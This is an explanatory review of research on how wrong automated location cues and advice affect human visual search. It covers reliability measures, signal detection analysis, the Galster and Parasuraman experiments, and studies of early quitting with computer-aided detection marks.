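# Over-reliance on Automated Cues in Visual Search: What Happens When the Aid Is Wrong and the Display Is Crowded

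## What is a cued search task, and how is harm from a wrong cue measured?

In a cued search task, a person in an experiment looks for a target on a display while an automated aid marks the target's likely location. Researchers use the task to measure how much an aid helps when it is right and how much harm it does when it is wrong. The same situation can arise wherever software points things out to a human searcher. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, mention radiologists looking for tumours, airport inspectors looking for weapons in X-ray images and soldiers looking for hostile targets.

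In a typical trial, a person studies a shape and then has to find it on a screen of 30 similar shapes. A computer marks the predicted target with a red ring. The person can compare the ringed shape with her memory and search the other 29 if it doesn't match, or she can press a key to accept the cue without checking.

The *set size* is the number of items that could be the target, including the target if present. In this display it is 30. Every item that is not the target is a *distractor*. The ring is a *cue*, which is *valid* on trials where it marks the target and *invalid* on trials where it marks something else. The *unaided baseline* is performance on the same or matched displays without a cue.

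*Cue reliability* is the share of trials on which the cue is right, but it depends on which trials one counts. Suppose that 50 of 100 trials have a target, and the aid marks the target on 45 of them and shows nothing on the other 5. On the 50 trials without a target, it shows nothing 35 times and marks a distractor 15 times. This aid is right on 80% of all trials, 90% of the trials with a target, and 75% of the trials where a mark appears. Each figure is a legitimate measure of reliability, and studies differ in which one they report.

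### The serial search equation

The simplest account of an unaided search is that the person inspects the items one at a time, in no particular order, and stops when she reaches the target. On average she will then have gone through half of the distractors, which gives

search time = a + nT/2

where n is the number of distractors, T is the time it takes to inspect one item and reject it, and a covers everything else, chiefly confirming the target and making the response.

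Warden and colleagues estimated the equation's constants from an earlier experiment, reported in *Visual Search in Augmented Reality* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2022). People sat in a room with 32 objects made of toy blocks and searched for one of them while wearing a headset that draws computer graphics over the wearer's view of the real world. The estimates were 4.6 seconds for a and 0.29 seconds for T. With 31 distractors, the equation gives 4.6 + (31 × 0.29)/2, or about 9.1 seconds. A perfect cue leaves only one object to inspect, so the time falls to a + T, about 4.9 seconds. The measured averages were 10.2 seconds without a cue and 4.87 seconds with an arrow that always pointed to the target. The predictions are fairly close, but this isn't a real test of the equation because the constants came from the same experiment.

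A perfect cue saves (n/2 − 1)T, so its value grows with the set size. With these constants it saves 0.7 seconds among 8 items, 4.2 among 32 and 8.8 among 64. A wrong cue should add almost no time. If the person inspects the marked distractor, rejects it and then searches the rest, the search takes a + (n + 1)T/2, which is only 0.15 seconds longer than with no cue, whatever the set size. Serious harm must therefore come from something the equation leaves out, such as accepting the marked item without a proper look, or early quitting. Early quitting means ending the search sooner than one would have without the cue, with part of the display unexamined.

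Many searches are only roughly serial. Michaelsen, Janczyk and Liesefeld (2026), in *Estimating stimulus-processing time via position slopes in visual search*, call the assumptions behind the equation "certainly wrong". People look first at the items most like the target and often give up before the end, both of which make T look shorter than it is. They also return to items they have already rejected, which makes it look longer. To avoid these problems, Michaelsen and colleagues had people search a ring of shapes in clockwise order, so that the target's position fixed how many items came before it. Each extra item took about 0.29 seconds for simple shapes and 0.38 for more complex ones. That is close to the figure from the toy blocks, but the objects and the task were too different to conclude much from the similarity.

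A thought experiment in Wolfe's *Visual Search Revived* (2016) shows what can go wrong. Someone looks for the name of a capital city in a display of words. If she is told that the name is in black, and half the words are red, the extra time per added word should halve, though she reads no faster than before. If only one word were black, the number of words would no longer affect her search time, which is what a perfect cue achieves. Wolfe concludes that search is neither serial nor parallel (parallel meaning that people process all items at once), but that the rise in search time with set size is still a useful measure of search efficiency. The equation is best taken as a first approximation for displays whose items look much alike.

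### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Search time does not measure mistakes. On trials where the target is present, reporting it is a *hit* and failing to report it is a *miss*. On trials where the target is absent, reporting one is a *false alarm* and saying "absent" is a *correct rejection*. The *hit rate*, the share of present targets that a person reports, is misleading on its own because someone who says "present" every time has a hit rate of 100%.

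Signal detection theory deals with this by separating how well a person can tell targets from non-targets from how readily she says "present". In the standard picture, which *Beyond detection rate* sets out in a short primer, each trial yields some amount of evidence for a target. There is more of it on average when a target is there, but noise blurs the difference, and the person says "present" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") expresses how far apart the two kinds of trial lie, and the *criterion*, c, expresses where she puts the cut-off. The usual formulas, which appear for example in *Mistaking imagination for reality*, are

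d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z turns a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. A higher c means more reluctance to say "present". The invented figures below assume 100 trials with a target and 100 without.

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | d′ | c |
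|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 70 | 30 | 20 | 80 | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| With a cue, readier to say "present" | 80 | 20 | 30 | 70 | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| With a cue, better at telling targets apart | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 1.68 | 0.00 |

Both cues raise the hit rate by ten points. The person who has only become more willing to say "present" also makes ten more false alarms, and her d′ is unchanged.

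The formulas fail when the hit rate is 100% or the false alarm rate is zero, because z is then infinite, so researchers add a small correction to the counts. In studies of fairly reliable aids, invalid cues are rare by design, and a participant may see only a handful. Extreme rates are therefore common on invalid-cue trials, which matter most here, and a d′ from those trials deserves some caution.

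### Benefits and costs in Posner's cueing task

Measuring separately how much a cue helps and how much it harms comes from basic research on attention that did not involve automation. The psychologist Michael Posner made the method famous, but in *Orienting of attention* (Posner, 2014) he credits it to J. A. Leonard, a researcher in Cambridge. In 1953 Leonard asked people to respond when one of six lights went out. On some trials he turned off three of the others beforehand, to see how long people needed to use the hint.

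Posner, Snyder and Davidson (1980), in *Attention and the Detection of Signals*, asked people to press a key as soon as a letter appeared to the left or right of the centre of a screen. An arrow or a plus sign appeared before the letter. The arrow pointed to the correct side 80% of the time, while the letter was equally likely to appear on either side after a plus sign. People took an average of 249 milliseconds to respond when the arrow was right (valid), 266 after the plus sign (neutral) and 297 when the arrow was wrong (invalid). The *benefit* is the neutral time minus the valid time, 17 milliseconds. The *cost* is the invalid time minus the neutral time, 31 milliseconds. The plus sign is needed to separate the two, because comparing right and wrong arrows gives only their sum, 48 milliseconds.

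The letter in this task appeared in an otherwise empty field, where it attracts attention by itself. Posner later argued that a wrong cue slowed people more than a correct cue helped them because advance notice adds little in an empty field, while moving attention away from the wrong place takes time. In a cluttered display, a correct cue also spares the person the search. Its benefit among 30 similar shapes should therefore be far larger than 17 milliseconds, but Posner's figures don't show how long the delay from a wrong cue would be.

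### Better perception or a change in the decision

A cue might improve what a person sees at the marked place by drawing attention there. It might instead leave perception unchanged and make the person willing to respond on weaker evidence from that place. Posner and colleagues favoured the attention explanation, but one of their pilot studies shows how strongly a cue can affect the decision. People had to press a key for a digit and hold back for a letter. At the expected position they were very fast, but they also pressed for letters far more often than elsewhere. When the researchers added a second key, so that people had to choose between "letter" and "digit", the speed gain remained and the extra errors disappeared.

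Luck and Thomas (1999), in *What variety of attention is automatically captured by peripheral cues?*, illustrate the decision account with an observer who has a faint impression of a 6 where the target was and a faint impression of a 4, which is only noise, somewhere else. She has to report one of them. If she reports whatever seems to be at the cued place, she will do well when the cue is valid and badly when it is not, even though the cue has not altered either impression.

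Luck and Thomas's experiment separated the cue's effect on perception from its effect on the decision. One of four boxes lit up briefly as the cue, then a target letter flashed in one of the boxes, followed by a patch of lines that cut short the view of it. In one condition, the lines covered only the target's box, so people knew where the target had been. Accuracy was about 6 percentage points higher after valid cues than after invalid ones. In the other condition, the remaining boxes held other letters and lines covered all four boxes, and the difference grew to about 15 points. If the perceptual effect is the same in both conditions, as Luck and Thomas assume, roughly 9 of the 15 points come from the decision. The cue influenced people in both ways even though it was right on only 25% of trials, which is chance with four boxes.

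Hawkins, Hillyard and colleagues (1990), in *Visual Attention Modulates Signal Detectability*, also found both. Their observers judged whether a faint dot had appeared in a particular box. For the easier dots near the centre of the screen, d′ averaged 2.74 after a valid cue, 2.89 after a neutral one and 2.33 after an invalid one. Observers also set a more lenient criterion at the cued place. Compared with the neutral cue, the invalid cue reduced sensitivity and the valid cue did not improve it, but Hawkins and colleagues doubted this comparison because their neutral cue lit up all four boxes at once, which may have made people more alert.

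When an automated cue is wrong, someone who sees the marked item better is more likely to notice that it is not the target, while someone who has lowered her standard of evidence for that place is more likely to accept a distractor there.

### Three comparisons

"Harm from a wrong cue" can refer to three different comparisons, which are easy to confuse. Suppose people find the target on 70% of trials without an aid, 90% with a valid cue and 50% with an invalid one, and the cue is valid on 80% of trials.

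Accuracy is 40 points lower with invalid cues than with valid ones. This gap shows that people use the cue, but it combines the help from right cues with the harm from wrong ones. If accuracy with invalid cues had been 70%, the same as with no cue, there would still be a gap of 20 points even though wrong cues did no harm.

Here, people perform 20 points worse with an invalid cue than with no cue. Only this comparison can show that performance has fallen below the unaided level, and it requires an unaided baseline.

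The aid's average effect is the difference between accuracy with the aid, over all trials, and accuracy without it. Aided accuracy is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50, or 82%, which is 12 points higher than without the aid. An aid can therefore clearly lower accuracy on the trials where it is wrong and still be well worth having overall.

The choice of baseline can change whether an effect looks like a benefit or a reduced cost. *The typical advantage of object-based attention reflects reduced spatial cost* (2017) added a neutral condition and found that an apparent benefit of attending to an object was only a smaller cost. The type of neutral cue may also matter, but the evidence is mixed. In *Large-scale examination of the benefit and cost of spatial attention*, Yeshurun and Luzardo (2024) tested 438 people and found robust benefits, while the costs depended on whether they measured speed or accuracy,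 the distance between cue and target, and the type of neutral cue. However, *Are there qualitative individual differences in spatial attention?* reports no significant difference between types of neutral cue.

Studies of automated aids mostly avoid the problem by leaving out the cue. This comparison also better matches the practical question of whether to install the aid. The safest baseline is a separate block of trials in which people know they have no aid. Trials in which the aid is on but marks nothing are a poor substitute, because people who trust the aid may take the missing mark as a sign that there is nothing to find.

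*Automation bias* is the tendency to adopt an aid's output without adequately checking the raw information, in this case the items on the display. *Over-reliance* means giving a cue more weight than its reliability warrants, so that its errors become the person's errors. A person can show one without the other. In the example above, a person who hardly checks the cue does 20 points worse than unaided whenever it is wrong, but still does 12 points better overall. We could call her over-reliant only if we showed that she could have done even better by giving the cue less weight.

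## What did the original Air Force experiments find?

The idea that a wrong cue does the most harm on a crowded display comes from three experiments by Scott Galster of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Raja Parasuraman of the Catholic University of America and their colleagues, published in 2001 and 2002. In all three, people had two and a half seconds to say whether a target was present among 10 to 30 distractors, sometimes with an automated cue. In the first experiment, accuracy fell after wrong cues only on the more crowded displays. The third experiment fits that idea poorly, because a cue to the target's location helped however crowded the display was, even when the cue was wrong half the time.

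Galster and Parasuraman later reviewed the series in a paper for the conference volume *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference*, edited by Vincenzi (2004). By then they mainly wanted to know whether an aid does more harm by giving wrong information or wrong advice.

### Status or recommendation

Crocoll and Coury had raised that question in a 1990 conference paper, *Status or recommendation*. People learned to recognise 10 friendly and 10 hostile aircraft and to treat any other type as unknown. They then decided whether to fire. A "tight" rule allowed them to fire only at hostile aircraft, and a "free" rule also allowed fire at unknown ones.

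After three training sessions, Crocoll and Coury divided the participants into four groups for a test of 200 trials. One group had no aid, one had a status aid that identified the aircraft, one had a recommendation on whether to fire, and one had both. The aid was right on 96% of trials.

All four groups made the correct decision more than 96% of the time, with no significant difference between them, but the aided groups were faster. Accuracy differed only on the eight trials where the aid was wrong. Galster and Parasuraman report that on those trials, people with the status aid were correct 95% of the time, people with both kinds of aid 86%, and people with only the recommendation 80%.

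This difference barely showed in overall accuracy because the aid was so rarely wrong. If accuracy drops from 96% to 80% on 4% of the trials, overall accuracy falls by only about 0.6 percentage points. The figures also rest on very few errors. Over eight trials, 95% correct means an average of 0.4 errors per person, and 80% means 1.6.

People given only a recommendation still overrode wrong advice about four times in five, so Crocoll and Coury's suspicion that they had followed it blindly is too strong. The comparison may also have favoured the status aid, because a wrong identification, unlike a wrong recommendation, can still point to the right action. For example, if the aid labels a hostile aircraft "unknown" under the free rule, someone who believes it will still correctly fire. How much this mattered depends on which mistakes the aid made.

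Later studies nevertheless suggested the same conclusion. Galster and Parasuraman organise them with a model that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. It classifies automation by the stage of a person's work it supports: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action or carrying the action out. In 2001 Sarter and Schroeder studied pilots in simulated flights as ice built up on the aircraft. When the aid was imperfect, pilots performed worse with a display that recommended actions than with one that only described the icing or with no aid.

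In 2002 Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar difference in a simulated command-and-control task. Wrong advice reduced performance more than wrong information did, and pushed it below the unaided level. Wrong advice also did more harm when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time, perhaps because people check a more reliable aid less. The same group also found that wrong advice did more harm than wrong information in two more experiments, one with a longer version of the task and one in which people did several tasks at once.

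### Earlier work on cued targets

In these studies people mostly had to interpret a situation. Galster's group wanted a simple search task, so they drew on research at the University of Illinois, where Christopher Wickens and his students studied aids that direct attention. Conejo (1997), an Air Force officer and one of those students, wrote a thesis titled *The Effects of Highlighting, Validity, and Feature Type on Air-to-Ground Target Acquisition*. Wickens, Conejo and Gempler followed it in 1999 with a paper on unreliable cues for pilots searching for targets on the ground or manoeuvring around other aircraft. Galster and Parasuraman cite that paper as a precedent for making the cue wrong on some trials so that they could compare valid and invalid cues.

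They also cite a 1999 article by Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, *Target cueing in visual search*. A 1998 technical report by the same three researchers, *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, describes an experiment in which a cue did harm even though it pointed at a real target. Sixteen people, half of them from the military, looked for tanks, soldiers and land mines in still pictures of hilly terrain. The pictures surrounded them in a virtual reality room, and they also monitored a second task on a nearer display. For half of the targets, an arrow pointed toward the target and turned into a frame once the target came into view.

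Some scenes also contained a nuclear device, which people did not expect, although they were told to report it before anything else. The cue helped people find the expected targets but drew their attention away from the unexpected ones. The researchers call this cognitive tunnelling. It was weaker when the frame sat on the target than when the arrow and frame stayed in the middle of the person's view.

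This kind of harm occurs while the cue is valid, so comparing valid with invalid cues cannot reveal it. The harm also requires a second item worth finding, but participants in Galster's experiments decided only whether one predefined target was present. The experiments therefore measured what happens when the cue itself is wrong.

### The 2001 experiment

The first paper in the series, *Effects of automated cueing on decision implementation in a visual search task*, compared search with and without a cue, which was wrong on some trials. The display held 10 or 20 distractors, and people had 2.5 seconds to report whether the target was present. The researchers called the cue a status cue, but its function differed from that of Crocoll and Coury's status aid. It gave people information for their search, and they had to recognise the target themselves.

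The cue helped more when there were more distractors. Accuracy was significantly lower when the cue was wrong than when it was right, but only with 20 distractors. Correct answers also took longer after a wrong cue, and longer with 20 distractors than with 10. The share of trials on which people ran out of time followed a similar pattern, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to unfinished searches rather than to people mistaking distractors for the target. The cue did not change how people rated their workload or confidence. If that result is reliable, designers would get little warning of the problem from people's own reports.

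The claim about crowded displays rests on this result, which is weaker than it sounds because Galster and Parasuraman's review reports a difference between right and wrong cues but doesn't compare wrong cues with no cue. The cue's benefit grew with the number of distractors, so the difference between right and wrong cues would have grown too, even if wrong cues did no harm.

Suppose that people without a cue are correct on 90% of trials with 10 distractors and 75% with 20. A right cue raises both figures to 95%. A wrong cue has no effect, because people see at once that the marked item is not the target and search as they would without a cue. The difference in accuracy between right and wrong cues is then 5 points with 10 distractors and 20 points with 20. An experiment could easily find the second difference significant and miss the first. The whole pattern would occur because people with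 a wrong cue don't get the help that a right cue gives.

The response times can be read the same way, because in the serial search equation, search takes much longer with a wrong cue than with a right one, but barely longer than with no cue. The 2001 result is therefore compatible with either serious harm or almost none on crowded displays.

### Adding advice and more distractors

The second experiment, published in 2002 as *Effects of information automation and decision-aiding cueing*, supplies the missing comparison. Galster, Bolia and Parasuraman kept the same basic task and added displays with 30 distractors. They also added a second aid that advised people whether to fire, modelled on Crocoll and Coury's recommendation. The five conditions were no aid, the location cue alone, the advice alone, both shown in the same place, and both shown separately.

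With either the location cue or the advice, accuracy was higher than without an aid when the aid was right, and lower when it was wrong. This is much better evidence of harm than the first experiment gives. However, the 2004 review does not break this result down by the number of distractors, so it does not show that the harm was greatest on the most crowded displays.

The second experiment also reversed the usual finding about advice, because accuracy differed more between right and wrong location cues than between right and wrong advice. Galster and Parasuraman conclude that wrong information did more damage than wrong advice in this task. But their measure again combines benefit and harm, so the difference may have been larger for the location cue mainly because it helped more when it was right.

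### The 2002 reliability experiment

The third experiment varied how often the aid was right. The researchers presented the experiment at a NATO symposium in Warsaw in October 2002 as *The application of a qualitative model of human-interaction with automation*. They assigned 24 people to three groups of eight, and the aid was right on 50% of trials for one group, 70% for another and 90% for the third. Everyone searched displays with 10, 20 and 30 distractors under four conditions: no aid, the location cue, "fire/no fire" advice, and both together.

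On each aided trial, the cue appeared for 300 milliseconds. After a 500-millisecond gap, the search display appeared for 2.5 seconds. Because the location cue was gone before the display appeared, people had to remember the location, which they don't need to do when a ring stays on the screen to mark the item.

The location cue raised accuracy above the unaided level at every set size and every level of reliability, including 50%. In the 2004 review, advice alone improved on unaided search only when it was right 90% of the time. At 70% it made almost no difference, and at 50% people did worse than without it. The NATO paper also found a loss when people received the location cue and the advice together. The location cue made people faster, and more so the more reliable it was, while people with advice took about as long as people with no aid, however reliable the advice was.

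The experiment doesn't show that a wrong location cue is harmless, because the results average over trials with right and wrong cues. Even at 50% reliability, wrong cues could have hurt performance without lowering the average, as long as right cues helped more. At 90% reliability, wrong cues have little effect on the average. If they lowered accuracy by 20 points, the average would fall by only 2.

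An accuracy of 50% means different things for the two kinds of aid. A mark on a randomly chosen item would be right about one time in 10 on the smallest displays and one time in 30 on the largest, so a location cue that marks the target half the time is very informative. Advice has only two possible values, so advice that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss. The best response is to ignore it, and anyone who managed to do so would perform at the unaided level.

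The drop with 50% advice is some of the clearest evidence of over-reliance in the series, because people should have given such advice no weight and apparently gave it some. The evidence is still thin, since it comes from only eight people. A useless signal before each display might also have distracted people who did not intend to follow it.

The researchers also tested for a three-way interaction between type of aid, reliability and number of distractors, which would have meant that the effect of an unreliable aid depended on how crowded the display was, and that this dependence differed between types of aid. They found no significant interaction. With eight people in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate effect, so the result does not show that crowding makes no difference. But it does not support the claim that unreliable cues impair performance mainly on the most crowded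 displays, which later experiments have tested more directly.

### Wrong information and wrong advice

The second and third experiments seem to disagree, but the same behaviour could explain both results, because the second separated right from wrong aids and the third averaged over them. In the second, a wrong location cue hurt performance more than wrong advice did. In the third, people always did better with the location cue than with the advice. The invented figures below assume that people are correct on 70% of trials without an aid.

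| | Correct when the aid is right | Correct when the aid is wrong | Average at 50% reliability | Average at 70% reliability | Average at 90% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location cue | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 84.5% | 91.5% |
| Advice | 76% | 62% | 69.0% | 71.8% | 74.6% |

When they are wrong, both aids lower accuracy below 70%, and the location cue lowers it more. Averaged over all trials, the location cue still helps at every level of reliability, while the advice is slightly harmful at 50%, makes little difference at 70% and helps at 90%. Both experiments showed this pattern. The example assumes that people treat a cue the same way however often it is right, which is probably false, but it shows that the location cue can do more harm when it is wrong and still be the better aid overall.

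The advice may have had so little effect because checking it took the same search people would have made with no aid. To check advice to fire, they had to find the target, and to check advice not to fire, they had to search the whole display. A location cue is easier to check because it only requires looking at one place. Advice to fire or not saves time only for people who accept it without checking, and the response times suggest that most people kept searching.

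Galster and Parasuraman argue more broadly that the results of their second experiment differed from those of the earlier studies because the harm from unreliable automation depends on the task. Their search task was mostly perceptual, since people had 2.5 seconds and could not decide until they had found the target or looked everywhere. The command-and-control trials lasted 10 seconds, and the icing problems often lasted more than 65 seconds. Those tasks required people to compare possible actions and their risks, which gives wrong advice more chance to mislead them.

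This is plausible, but the pilots had more time than the searchers, more options to weigh and a different kind of aid. The comparison therefore cannot show which of these differences made wrong advice so harmful.

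## How far below unaided performance does a wrong cue push people?

In the best-controlled experiment on this question, people without an aid found 63% of the targets, while people with a fairly reliable cue found only 42% when the cue was wrong. A much less reliable cue in the same experiment did almost no harm. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, obtained both results from 163 people, mostly recruited online. Other experiments with untrained participants found losses ranging from almost nothing to more than 50 percentage points. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted as a wrong cue and what they compared it with.

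### Circles around the wrong letter

Participants looked for a T among Ls. Each display held 12 grey, partly transparent letters, turned at random angles, on a noisy background that imitated breast tissue in an X-ray. A third of the trials had a T. People had up to 20 seconds to press one key for "present" or another for "absent". After 50 practice trials, they did 300 more without feedback.

Moher and colleagues randomly assigned people to three groups, which all searched the same images. One group never saw a cue. For the other two, a red circle surrounded one letter on every trial with a T and on half of the trials without one. When there was a T, the circle was on it 75% of the time for one group and 25% of the time for the other. The researchers told these two groups only that the circle would sometimes mark the target.

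With the 75% cue, people found 89% of the Ts when the circle was right and 42% when it was wrong. People found 63% without an aid, so a right circle raised detection by 26 points and a wrong one lowered it by 21. With the 25% cue, people found 84% when the circle was right and 62% when it was wrong, so a wrong circle caused no measurable loss. They were still using the circle, because they found a marked T in 2.4 seconds on average, compared with 3.3 seconds for a T without an aid.

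This fits poorly with the idea that any conspicuous mark cuts a search short by grabbing attention. In 2020, Moher found that a conspicuous item that was never the target made people give up sooner and miss more targets. If conspicuous items always had this effect automatically, the 25% cue should have had it too.

The two response keys also help explain the extra misses with the 75% cue. Someone who mistook the circled L for a T would have pressed "present", which was correct if there was a T elsewhere, so the extra misses came from people who pressed "absent". The circled letters don't seem to have fooled many people. On trials without a T, the 75% group made false alarms 4% of the time when there was a circle and 6% when there was none, which is not a significant difference. Most people apparently rejected the circled L and then failed to find the T.

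The average response times for correct answers, shown in seconds in the table, suggest why. The unaided group saw the same images without the circles.

| | No aid | 25% cue | 75% cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| T present, circle on the T | 3.27 | 2.41 | 1.55 |
| T present, circle on an L | 3.27 | 3.58 | 3.39 |
| No T, circle on an L | 4.45 | 4.51 | 3.28 |
| No T, no circle | 4.38 | 4.43 | 3.53 |

Early quitting is easiest to see on trials without a T, because response time on those trials measures how long people look before giving up. When a circle was on an L, the 75% group gave up 1.17 seconds sooner than the unaided group, while the 25% group gave up no sooner.

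If the chance of finding a T grows in proportion to the time spent looking, cutting the search from 4.45 to 3.28 seconds would lower the hit rate from 63% to about 46%, close to the observed 42%. This suggests that early quitting could explain most of the loss, though the estimate is crude because response times include more than looking.

Most of the early quitting looks like a general habit that people form when they work with a good aid. The 75% group gave up 0.85 seconds sooner than the unaided group even when there was no circle on the screen. A wrong circle shortened the search by only another quarter of a second.

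One complication is that a display without a circle never contained a T in this experiment, so anyone who noticed could safely have stopped searching at once. But people do not seem to have noticed. The 75% group guessed that a T was present on 18% of trials without a circle, and the 25% group, for whom the same rule held, did not speed up.

When people did find a T despite a misplaced circle, they took about as long as unaided people. Moher and colleagues had expected a delay, and suggest that the circle may have prompted people to start searching sooner. The serial search equation predicts hardly any delay. Early quitting would also hide some of the delay, because the average leaves out searches that would have succeeded slowly if people hadn't given up.

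### Was it reasonable to stop looking?

Moher and colleagues conclude that the early quitting was at least partly a strategy. Of each person's 300 trials, 100 had both a T and a circle, and another 100 had a circle but no T. For the 75% group, the circle was on an L in 125 trials, and 25 of those (20%) had a T elsewhere. For the 25% group, it was on an L in 175 trials, and 75 of those (43%) had a T elsewhere.

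Before looking at the circle, a person should put the chance of a T at 33%. Finding the circle on an L should lower that estimate in the 75% group and raise it in the 25% group. When asked at the end, people estimated 23% and 37%, respectively. Moher and colleagues give the correct answers as 12.5% and 37.5%, but those are shares of all circles, including those on a T. The correct shares of misplaced circles are 20% and 43%, so people's guesses for the 75% cue were closer to the truth than the paper suggests.

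So people with the 75% cue had some reason to search less after a wrong circle. Whether they searched too little depends on how much a missed target matters compared with a second or so of extra searching. Moher and colleagues point out that a more thorough search would have had little downside for these people except the extra time.

The 75% cue also clearly helped overall. The group using it found 78% of all targets, compared with 63% for the unaided group, and d′ was 2.87 compared with 2.12. If people kept using the cue in the same way, then with gains and losses of this size it would have to be wrong on more than half of the target-present trials before it lowered average performance.

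### Eye movements and rare targets

An earlier eye-tracking experiment also suggests that people leave part of the display unexamined. In 2012 Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe had people search for a T among Ls, with red circles modelled on the marks that *computer-aided detection* (CAD) software puts on suspicious places in medical images. According to Moher and colleagues, people were more likely to miss a target when a mark was on something else, and they looked at less of the display when marks were present.

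Their response times, however, did not show the usual signs of early quitting. They may have spent the time they saved looking longer at the marked items. Some displays also had several marks, which makes it harder to trace a miss to one wrong cue.

The results for rare targets are more confusing. Also in 2012, Russell and Kunar published a similar experiment, with most of the data from a condition where only 2% of trials had a target. Cues affected accuracy much as they did in the other experiments, and people missed unmarked targets more often. But people responded faster with no cue than when a cue marked a distractor, whereas in Moher's 75% group, people gave up sooner when there was a circle.

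Moher and colleagues suggest that Russell and Kunar's participants had learned how unlikely a target was after a misplaced cue. That would explain why they gave up early on those trials, but not why they gave up even earlier without a cue. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, used the same proportions of right, wrong and missing cues as Russell and Kunar, so their trial counts show what people could have learned. At 2% prevalence, a target was present on 1.7% of the trials with a misplaced cue and 0.5% of the trials with no cue. A target was therefore even less likely when there was no cue, so it makes sense that people gave up sooner on those trials.

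The same reasoning doesn't explain why Moher's 75% group gave up sooner with a misplaced circle, since a T was present on 20% of those trials and on none of the trials without a circle. Something else must have differed, perhaps how much people searched. When targets are very rare, people may hardly search at all, so checking the marked item noticeably lengthens their short response times.

The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because it concerns only the difference between trials with and without a mark for people who have an aid. In Moher's experiment, that difference was only a quarter of a second, smaller than the difference between people with a good aid and people without one. Russell and Kunar's participants responded faster without a cue, but this does not show that they searched as thoroughly as unaided people would have.

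### A misleading baseline

Kunar and colleagues ran five experiments with real breast X-rays. In the simplest experiment that used cues, 24 people looked for a single known type of cancer that the researchers had pasted into normal images. On trials with a cancer, a red box surrounded it 60% of the time, appeared elsewhere 20% of the time and was absent the other 20%. Each person did 200 trials in which cancers appeared half the time, and 5,000 trials over five sessions in which they appeared 2% of the time.

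When cancers were rare, people missed 5.6% of them with the box in the right place, 14.8% with the box in the wrong place and 25.8% with no box. People therefore missed fewer cancers with a wrong cue than with none, but the trials without a box are not a true unaided baseline, because they were mixed in with the others and the researchers had told people that the box would most likely mark the cancer if there was one.

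Another of the experiments provides a better baseline. A different group of 24 people searched the same kind of image without any aid and missed 10.2% of the rare cancers. Compared with that, the miss rate was 4.6 percentage points higher when the aid boxed the wrong place and 15.6 points higher when it marked nothing. The comparison is rough because the unaided group did only 1,000 trials at this prevalence, but it reverses the conclusion about wrong boxes. It also suggests that an aid may do more harm by marking nothing than by marking the wrong place.

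When half of the images had a cancer, unaided people missed only 0.7% of the cancers. A wrong box raised the figure to 2.5%, but the task was too easy for us to conclude much about harm.

The losses were larger when people had to look for several kinds of mass, some cancerous and some benign. When masses appeared on half of the trials, unaided people missed 8.5% of the cancers. In a separate experiment with the boxes, people missed 2.1% when the box was right and 24.8% when it was wrong. False alarms also rose, from 10.8% of normal images without the aid to 45.6% of the normal images that had a box.

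Unlike Moher's participants, these people both missed targets outside the marked area and reported targets that did not exist. Their d′, calculated from the group averages, was about 2.6 without the aid and 0.8 with a wrong box. Some of this drop may come from differences between the two groups, since the aided group's d′ was only about 1.7 even on trials without a box. In another experiment, where half of the trials contained masses, the loss was smaller, and people missed 17.7% of the cancers after a wrong box.

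The size of the loss can also vary. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, reduced it with a strong warning. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found fewer misses when the marks appeared only after a first search.

### When the aid marks a look-alike

The most dramatic figures come from Warden and colleagues, who had 56 people search a room for one of 48 objects made of toy blocks. Before each trial, a headset showed an image of the target for five seconds. During the search, it gave one of three cues or none: an arrow pointing to an object, a small map of the room with the object marked, or a picture of the target that stayed in view. The cues were always right for half of the participants and wrong on 17% of trials for the other half.

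Without a cue, people were correct on about 65% of trials. With the arrow, accuracy was 89% when the cue was right and 13% when it was wrong. The map gave almost the same results as the arrow. With the picture, accuracy was 80% when the cue was right and 43% when it was wrong.

The arrow seems to have lowered performance by 52 points compared with no aid, but this test differs from one with a misplaced circle. On the trials that Warden and colleagues counted as cue errors, the target was not in the room, and the arrow pointed to a look-alike that differed from it in two features, such as colour and shape. To be correct, people had to notice the difference and select a blue block that stood for "not present". Because there was no target to find elsewhere, the experiment measured how often people accepted the look-alike.

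The unaided accuracy of 65% is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of a wrong cue, because it comes mainly from trials in which the target was present. People without an aid might also have chosen the look-alike. There were eight look-alikes, two for each condition, which suggests that people also saw some without a cue, but Warden and colleagues do not report accuracy on those trials separately.

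The picture is a better baseline for judging the arrow's effect. On error trials, it still showed the object the person had studied, and only the room had changed. The picture was therefore not really wrong, yet more than half of the time people failed to report that the target was missing. Much of the low accuracy with the arrow must come from the difficulty of telling the objects apart. The 30-point gap between accuracy with the picture (43%) and with the arrow (13%) is a more reasonable estimate of the arrow's harm than 52 points. Even 30 points may be too high, because the picture made a look-alike easier to spot than it would have been from memory.

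Warden and colleagues first give accuracy with the picture on error trials as 43%, but later write that people correctly chose the blue block 57% of the time. The lower figure is probably right, because they also mention an error rate of about 60% with the picture. It would also fit their report that people overrode wrong cues on 23% of trials across all three types if accuracy with the map was also about 13%, since 13%, 13% and 43% average to exactly 23%.

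Each person had only two error trials with each cue, so the 13% is about seven correct answers out of 56. The difference between the arrow and the picture is still large enough to be statistically convincing.

When the arrow was wrong, people who followed it took 11 seconds on average, while those who correctly overrode it took 41. Overriding took longer because people who noticed a mismatch still had to search the rest of the room to be sure that the target was missing. Accepting the arrow therefore saved about half a minute, which was tempting for anyone who was unsure about the marked object and knew that the arrow was usually right.

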